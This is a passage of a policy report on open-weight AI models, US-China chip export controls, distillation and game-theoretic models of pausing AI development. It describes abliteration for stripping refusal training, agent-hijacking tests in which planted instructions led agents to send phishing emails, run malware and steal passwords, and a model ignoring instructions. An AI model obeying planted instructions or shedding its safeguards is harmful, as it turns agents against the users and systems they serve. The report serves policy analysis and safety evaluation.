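| Ultra Long Horizon: very long tasks, Amazon's private test | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE: coding, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: coding, public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1: science, public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

On AI SWE, Amazon's open-weight Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo cost about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

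Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of nine public ones. Amazon argues that its private tests are the most objective because no developer could have trained on the questions. Kimi's lead on the public tests may indeed partly reflect such training. But Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses and probably built Ergo with similar work in mind, so those tests may favor Ergo.

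Ergo also shows that American companies can have commercial reasons to publish weights. Amazon rents out computers, so it can earn money when customers run a free model on them. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, sells the chips that models run on. Anthropic lacks these incentives because its main product is access to its models. A subsidy for open weights would therefore have to be very large to persuade Anthropic, and it might pay Amazon to do what Amazon would do anyway.

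### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor for suspicious use, block dangerous requests, ban customers, repair failed safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order would have achieved almost nothing, because every downloaded copy would have kept working.

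A model's training to refuse harmful requests is released along with its weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo it. One method, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it complies. Engineers find the pattern behind the refusals and edit the weights to remove it, without retraining the model from scratch. According to the House report, GLM-5.3 originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and an estimated $4,400 of work reduced this to between 3% and 6%. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200, and a small criminal group could afford either amount.

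Outsiders cannot monitor private copies, either. An organization that runs a model itself has to do its own logging, access control and testing, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains. A careful bank may apply these safeguards better than the developer would, but criminals will not apply them.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's first large study of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides the jailbreak test, which R1-0528 failed badly, CAISI tested "agent hijacking," in which an attacker plants instructions in the email or documents that an AI agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents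 sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party claims as the American ones.

Later tests gave more varied results. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese but only 7% when it asked in English. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards never stopped it from trying. Because the network had no active defenders, the test shows that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems but doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

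Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build attacks without giving a reason. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and its superiors have used its work in that competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates." A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders held the results back for months. This political involvement is a reason to check CAISI's findings rather than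 dismiss them. Its favorable results for GLM-5.2 suggest that its testers don't simply produce the answers Lutnick would like.

Other testers broadly agree about the newest models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 complex attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.

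These results do not show that openness causes weak safeguards. DeepSeek differs from Anthropic in its country, budget and priorities as well as in publishing its weights, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking although its weights were public. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without outside filters, but tested the safeguards of American models with such filters switched on. This comparison fairly reflects what an attacker would face, but it is a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model. A model's resistance to clever prompts depends mostly on the developer's effort. Openness becomes the problem when an attacker edits the weights, and no developer has found a reliable defense against that.

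### Attackers are using open models

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

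The House chairs give the example of an attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days, in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Price helps explain the appeal. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, but an attacker may accept that if about 70 attempts cost the same as one with Claude. The resold access in the British report shows that keeping weights private doesn't keep criminals out entirely, but it does give the developer a chance to notice them and close the account.

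### The case for openness

Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own machines. Some of AISI's safety research needs direct access to weights because it studies what happens inside a model. Researchers who work only through a company's service see the model's answers and have to rely on the company for any other information about it.

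Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few companies and on the governments that control them. The provider of a closed model can raise its price, change it without notice or withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under the June order. A foreign government that saw this could reasonably prefer a weaker model that nobody can switch off. If the United States offers only closed models, that government may choose a Chinese open-weight model.

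Defenders benefit from open models as well. A hospital can use one to look for flaws in its software without sending confidential records to another company. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, although they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI also gains if customers avoid such models. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that requiring licenses for open models on the grounds that they are dangerous would violate the free-market principles behind American innovation.

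Some supporters add that American restraint achieves little, because anyone who wants an open model can download a Chinese one. Whether this is true depends on what the next American model could do that the models already available cannot.

### What one more open model adds

Releasing an American model's weights adds little danger if the model is no better at hacking or biology than the best Chinese open model. Ergo may well meet this condition, since it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on most public tests. But those tests don't measure skill at hacking or making weapons, so somebody should test those skills separately before a release.

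A stronger model is different because it can give attackers a new ability, as GLM-5.3 did. Anthropic's researchers gave several models 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of them, GLM-5.3 completed 4% and Claude Mythos Preview completed 6%. On another test, which asked for complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Before GLM-5.3 came out, none of the Chinese models that attackers could download had completed any of the tasks in the first test.

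The same episode shows that withholding a model's weights can help defenders even if China later catches up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai published the weights of a model with similar skills less than five months later. If Anthropic had published its own weights in April, attackers would have had the same tool as soon as defenders did. The head start helped less than the number of flaws suggests, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it.

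The value of a head start also depends on the type of danger. A software company can often fix a vulnerability in days or weeks, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. A five-month delay would help much less against a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon, so the case for never publishing such a model is stronger.

American and Chinese laboratories can each argue that the other side will publish anyway, and cite the other's releases to justify their own. If each side publishes a model only slightly better than the other's last one, no single release adds much danger, but a year of such releases could add a great deal. Publishing the best American weights would also let Chinese companies download them, build on them and erase the American lead in a day. The United States can instead compete for users by publishing models somewhat behind the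 frontier.

### Delays, stages and smaller models

Z.ai itself tried a middle course. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it tested its safeguards with selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of attacks, with no end date for the restriction.

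Two weeks is enough to find some weaknesses but not to repair much of the world's software. Even after the extra work, Fasano and colleagues got around the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. A longer delay would be more useful. A developer could sell access to a model first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only after defenders have had several months with a model of similar ability. The developer would lose some users, but perhaps not many. Ergo became the leading American open-weight model although it was about six months behind the best closed ones.

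Developers can also publish a smaller model and keep the largest private. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has less than half as many parameters as the full GLM-5.3, but by September 2 it had been downloaded almost five times as often as the full model. Flash's more permissive license may also have contributed, but its popularity suggests that a country can win many users without publishing its most capable model. For biology, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that someone who removes the safeguards gets less dangerous information from the model. This works poorly for hacking, because repairing software requires understanding how it breaks.

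Governments can encourage these practices more easily than they can require them. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk." In the United States, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that export controls can help only at certain points, because developers have no control over weights they have already published.

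If the US government paid for American open models, as Chan suggests, it could require independent testing and a staged release in return. It could also refuse to fund any model that would give attackers an ability they couldn't already get by downloading another model. Those conditions would not bind a company that needs no subsidy, such as Amazon.

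## Restricting China's access to chips and models

Governments can make new models harder to train, though they cannot recall published ones. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In 2026 it also began to act against distillation, which gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of American models without all the computing used to train them. China is now preparing its own export controls.

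### From fewer chips to more safety

The US government limits the chips China can buy and the tools its factories need to make their own. This should leave Chinese developers with less compute, so that they run fewer experiments and fall further behind. American developers should then gain lead time, which they could use for testing and safety research.

The controls do nothing to make companies take that last step. Their official purpose is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage."

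There is some evidence that companies have used a lead to spend time on safety. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when some experts put the American lead at three years. But most of that work came before the controls could have had any effect. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to do work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Google, Meta and xAI were also competing with OpenAI at the time, so the shorter tests can't be attributed to Chinese competition alone.

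Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of limited access giving defenders a head start. But its American competitor OpenAI soon opened the comparable GPT-5.5 to everyone, which removed much of that head start before a Chinese competitor did.

The Trump administration has not required companies to use any of the American lead over China to work on safety. Using the lead to pause AI development, as some have proposed, would need a rule that binds all American laboratories.

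### Chip controls and their reversals

The October 2022 controls blocked chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year after the first controls, Washington blocked the H800 too. By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on them (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

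In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more chipmaking equipment to US export controls, along with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also extended the controls to some equipment made in other countries. The equipment controls work slowly, but China can't get around them by renting a foreign data center, because a chip factory needs the machines on site.

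US policy on finished chips has changed direction several times. After the 2023 rules, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It has limited computing power but fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to export it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

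In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25% share. Export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is calculating speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the roughly 2,400 of the H20, which his administration had blocked in April. A January 2026 rule let officials approve H200 sales case by case, up to half the volume sold in the United States. Beijing's own approval process then held back purchases.

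These deals gave the government a share of the revenue, and so a financial reason to approve exports that it had restricted for national security. That revenue does not reduce any risk the chips pose to the United States.

### The rule issued before the Shenzhen summit

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, the administration tightened the controls again. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the rule's two main parts.

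Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a license.

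The limit of 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100 chips, is low enough to stop frontier training but not the training of a good 2024 model. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so a cluster of 760 H100s could repeat that training in about five months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which American and Chinese regulators have both used as a marker for very powerful models, would be about 30 times as large and would take the same cluster more than ten years.

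The limit applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those scattered chips would be of little use for one huge training run, which needs chips that constantly exchange data, but they would work well for running models for customers. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for shopping and social media. The same chips can train a language model, so officials will have to check how renters use them.

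The way the administration made the rule raises questions about accountability. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The rule took effect before the 60-day period for public comment. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data center deals "contestable."

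The Commerce Department was under pressure to act. Since 2024, it and the Justice Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meetings with Beijing, and the rule's timing fits that pattern. A control that looks negotiable is less of a deterrent, because buyers can hope that the next deal will remove it.

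### Distillation

Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over sending huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model and training on the answers, in breach of the terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It used internet addresses and other account data to attribute more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had disguised their requests by routing them through third parties. Both American companies compete with the ones they accused, and neither published the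 records outsiders would need to check the claims.

Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that Chinese companies copied all of Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Claude's answers are still valuable because a nearly finished model can learn from them how to reason through a problem or use software. This fits Chan's view that distillation explains only part of China's progress.

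The White House responded in April 2026 with a memo from Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He wrote that the government would share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate their defenses, and look for ways to hold the groups accountable.

Most of the practical work falls to the companies, which can close suspicious accounts, verify customers' identities and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning. These measures burden honest customers, and a business that tests Claude with thousands of questions can look much like a competitor distilling it. But they have a safety benefit that chip controls lack, because a distilled model may pick up dangerous skills without the refusals and monitoring that limit their use in the original.

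### How much time the controls buy

A rough calculation shows what a shortage of compute should do to China's position. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and the compute behind the best models grows g times a year. If nothing else differed, the follower would trail by

log R / log g years

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, going by the two countries' shares of the world total since 2022. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If it grows 4.5-fold a year, a sevenfold gap should put China about 16 months behind. The 2026 evidence suggests that China is three to seven months behind, so other factors have made up for roughly 9 to 13 months.

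The formula leaves a lot out, including any difference in the share of compute each country puts into its best models and anything the follower learns from the leader. It does show why tighter controls bring smaller gains than officials might expect, since each further halving of China's compute would add only five or six months to its lag. Anthropic estimates that tighter controls would give the United States 11 times as much compute as China. Under the formula, that implies a lag of about 19 months, within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic promises. But the formula is already wrong by most of a year for the present gap.

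Chips rented abroad are probably one of the largest reasons for the error. By the same formula, if they supplied half the computing power Chinese developers use, cutting them all off would delay China by five or six months. The November rule won't cut them all off, and its effect won't be visible before the 90-day deadline passes in February 2027.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Later reporting suggests the trade has been large. According to a headline carried with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, Huang's ties to the Megaspeed executive enabled over $7 billion in sales to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would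 buy more than 230,000 chips.

China's own chips have made less difference so far. Chinese suppliers have won a large share of their home market, but the controls keep Nvidia's best products out of it, so a large share does not mean a large amount of compute. Controls on chipmaking tools help keep Huawei's output far below Nvidia's and may turn out to matter more than any limit on finished chips.

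AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) concludes that the chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead while Chinese companies find ways to narrow the gap. The numbers support both claims. China would probably be closer without the controls, though nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls seem to have gained fewer months than the difference in compute suggests.

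### Did the controls push China toward open models?

Jin and colleagues tested whether Chinese developers put more effort into open models that they can run and modify themselves when they can't rely on American chips and services. They counted "forks" on the software site GitHub. A developer forks a project by making a personal copy of it, often to change it.

They compared the weeks before and after four American policy events: the signing of the CHIPS Act in August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the rule of December 2024. They measured how much forking of projects related to language models changed in China, subtracted the change in the United States, and then subtracted the same difference for other kinds of software. This method, called a triple difference, removes trends that affect all Chinese developers or all language-model projects equally, but not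 the effect of anything else that changed only Chinese interest in language models around the time of a policy event.

Around the four events, weekly forks (copies) per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra fork of each project every seven or eight weeks.

The researchers didn't know where each developer was, so they assigned forks made up to hour 17 of the day to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's records normally use Universal Time, and if these did, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Some of the events also coincided with other news. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, which could have caused a burst of forking even without the rule. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidizes American factories,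 so it is an odd test of the effect of restrictions.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on saving compute grew relative to American research after 2022. They counted papers, though, so some of the increase may reflect the overall growth of Chinese AI research. They describe their results as associations, and note that both governments favored open-source AI before the controls. The findings fit the idea that the controls encouraged open models in China, but don't establish it. Chinese developers had other good reasons to publish their weights, such as attracting foreign users.

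### China's own export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalog of banned and restricted exports. The ban would cover models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters of restricted technologies would need a license.

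华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, gives some of the thresholds, including training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and performance among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the second. A model could stop meeting the third simply because foreign competitors improved.

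The draft's exemptions are broad. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or access through websites, apps and other online services. A company publishing a new open model would get a simplified, nearly automatic license. The draft has not stopped open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed an interim registration by October 22, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

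| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Advanced chips, chipmaking tools and large-scale remote use of chips | Some models and agents, chip designs and links for large computing clusters |
| Online access | License needed to supply data centers that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Exempt |
| Published models | Not controlled | Exempt if already public; simplified license for new releases |
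| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Draft, with registration already required for some transfers |

The Chinese draft, which would control exports of the country's most powerful models, closely resembles a US control that Washington repealed a month later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were published. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights, in the November 2026 rule.

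China and the United States can each use export controls to retaliate against the other's. In October 2025 China followed American practice by claiming authority over some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The United States claims similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended its rule after Trump and Xi met later that month. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a deadline in the two countries' minerals deal was again approaching when Washington issued its November 2026 rule.

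The United States has also moved toward Chinese practice. Beijing has long kept ChatGPT and many other foreign online services out of China, and members of Congress now want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive American systems. Washington briefly used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models. In July 2026, the research firm Trivium China said Chinese open models were under pressure from both governments, with Beijing limiting their spread abroad and Washington limiting their spread in the United States.

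China's commerce ministry calls its revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The ministry also says the revision is partly meant to prevent misuse, for example of AI that can write and alter malicious software by itself. But the published thresholds don't include a model's hacking skill, and a nearly automatic license for open releases would do little to stop a dangerous one. The draft may mainly give officials advance notice of each release and a legal basis for refusing one later, much as China's chatbot registry became a license.

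### Less able to race, or more willing?

The controls make China less able to race by reducing its compute, but they may also make it more willing to race, because a government that thinks its rival wants to hold it down has more reason to fear the rival's success. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion," according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

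In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, greater capability and greater hostility each make a lagging country more likely to deploy a dangerous technology. Chip controls lower China's capability but raise hostility, and the model can't show which effect is stronger in practice.

Beijing's actions since 2022 suggest that the controls changed its industrial policy more than its plans for AGI. It put more money into chips and discouraged purchases from Nvidia, but it didn't gather the country's compute into one project. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, and had set up its main semiconductor fund in 2014. The controls made that policy more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

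The type of restriction also matters. An American company that blocks fraudulent accounts is protecting its own service, and Beijing can hardly present that as an attack on China's development. Limits on chipmaking tools provoke more anger, but they are hard to evade and last for years. The reversals over the H20 and H200 were the worst outcome for the United States, because they gave Chinese companies a reason not to depend on American suppliers and might still let China get the chips.

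## Agreeing with China to slow down

Export controls are meant to slow only China, whereas an agreement would slow both countries, so neither would lose ground by keeping its word. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither promised to slow down. How willing they are to go further depends on how dangerous each thinks a race would be and whether it could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

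### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If the winner paused, its system is safe. If it raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. When the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When the winner loses control, both states lose C.

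Racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. The improvement is smaller when σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, is larger. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even though its rival races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are:

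| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals (P = 50%) | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |
| Leader (P = 73%) | Any C | C above 0.70 |
| Follower (P = 27%) | C above 1.57 | C above 3.63 |

Two equal rivals both race if C is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. In between, they are in a Stag Hunt.

When rivals are unequal and a loss of control is exactly as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), the leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower then races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%. A follower must fear catastrophe more than a leader does before it will pause, so an agreement may depend more on how Beijing sees the danger than on how Washington does. An agreement is also easier to reach when losing is less bad. If W were 0.7, equal rivals could agree to pause at any C above 0.23.

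Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that year. China signed the declaration, but the polls are mostly American and Trump has revoked the order. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a pause carries no risk, which makes pausing look better than it would if some danger remained.

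### Why secrecy tempts each side to cheat

Real rivals can change course when they see what the other is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) again models two firms rather than two countries, but its firms can speed up or slow down at any time.

The firms' top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a slower fixed speed, g. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous a race would be:

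- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace and they race.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival always races, so constant racing is no longer stable.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up, raising g to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier, because firms that limit themselves to its pace give up less growth.

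Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can see its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its new model. A firm can speed up secretly during the delay and build a lead that it keeps after the rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough.

The longest tolerable delay grows with the danger. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the second limit is about seven times the first. Rivals who see only a moderate danger therefore need to watch each other much more closely than rivals who see a severe one.

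Laboratories often use a model internally well before they release it, so this delay exists in practice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Doing this between countries would mean letting foreigners or a neutral body into laboratories that each government regards as vital to its security.

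### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets about 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

The chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27% if both do. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A 24-month pause by both cuts the risk to 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would be overtaken. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's program. If both programs run to completion, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

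Each country would still be tempted to continue in secret. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and a secret breakthrough that the rival fails to notice in time is worth 3.2. If the rival does notice in time, the two countries race. When the chance of this is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause if p is above about 32%.

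Inspectors therefore don't have to be certain of catching a cheat. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed prices, inspectors with that budget need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of detection, so the agreement holds only if a cheat would need at least that long to catch up.

The time a cheat needs keeps shrinking, because both countries go on adding chips during the pause. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In the main example it drops below 6.9 at month 18.9, and the agreement then stops being worth its cost, although neither country's AI has improved. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date:

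| Assumption | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

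Gan invented the payoffs and monitoring costs, so these dates are not forecasts, but they suggest that a pause with China would be harder to sustain than the main example implies. In that example, the follower's own research is as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, whereas China has about a seventh of America's compute. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so China's own research would run at about 38% of the American speed. Gan's agreement holds until month 8.0 if the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, but only until month 2.5 if it runs at 42%.

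Growth in compute limits how long a treaty can last, so one that also stopped both countries from adding chips would in principle last longer. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A," which Gan uses as a test case, proposes a pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need limits on adding chips, much cheaper monitoring, or both.

Extreme danger can also weaken an agreement. The leader's threat to resume work deters cheating only if the follower believes it. When a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower pull ahead than restart, so the follower has no reason to believe the threat. In Gan's model, the threat becomes believable once about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

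### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Most of the pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside American AI companies. In July, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,100 people signed at first, and Fudenberg and Koh count 1,386 signatures by September. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown to let safety research catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

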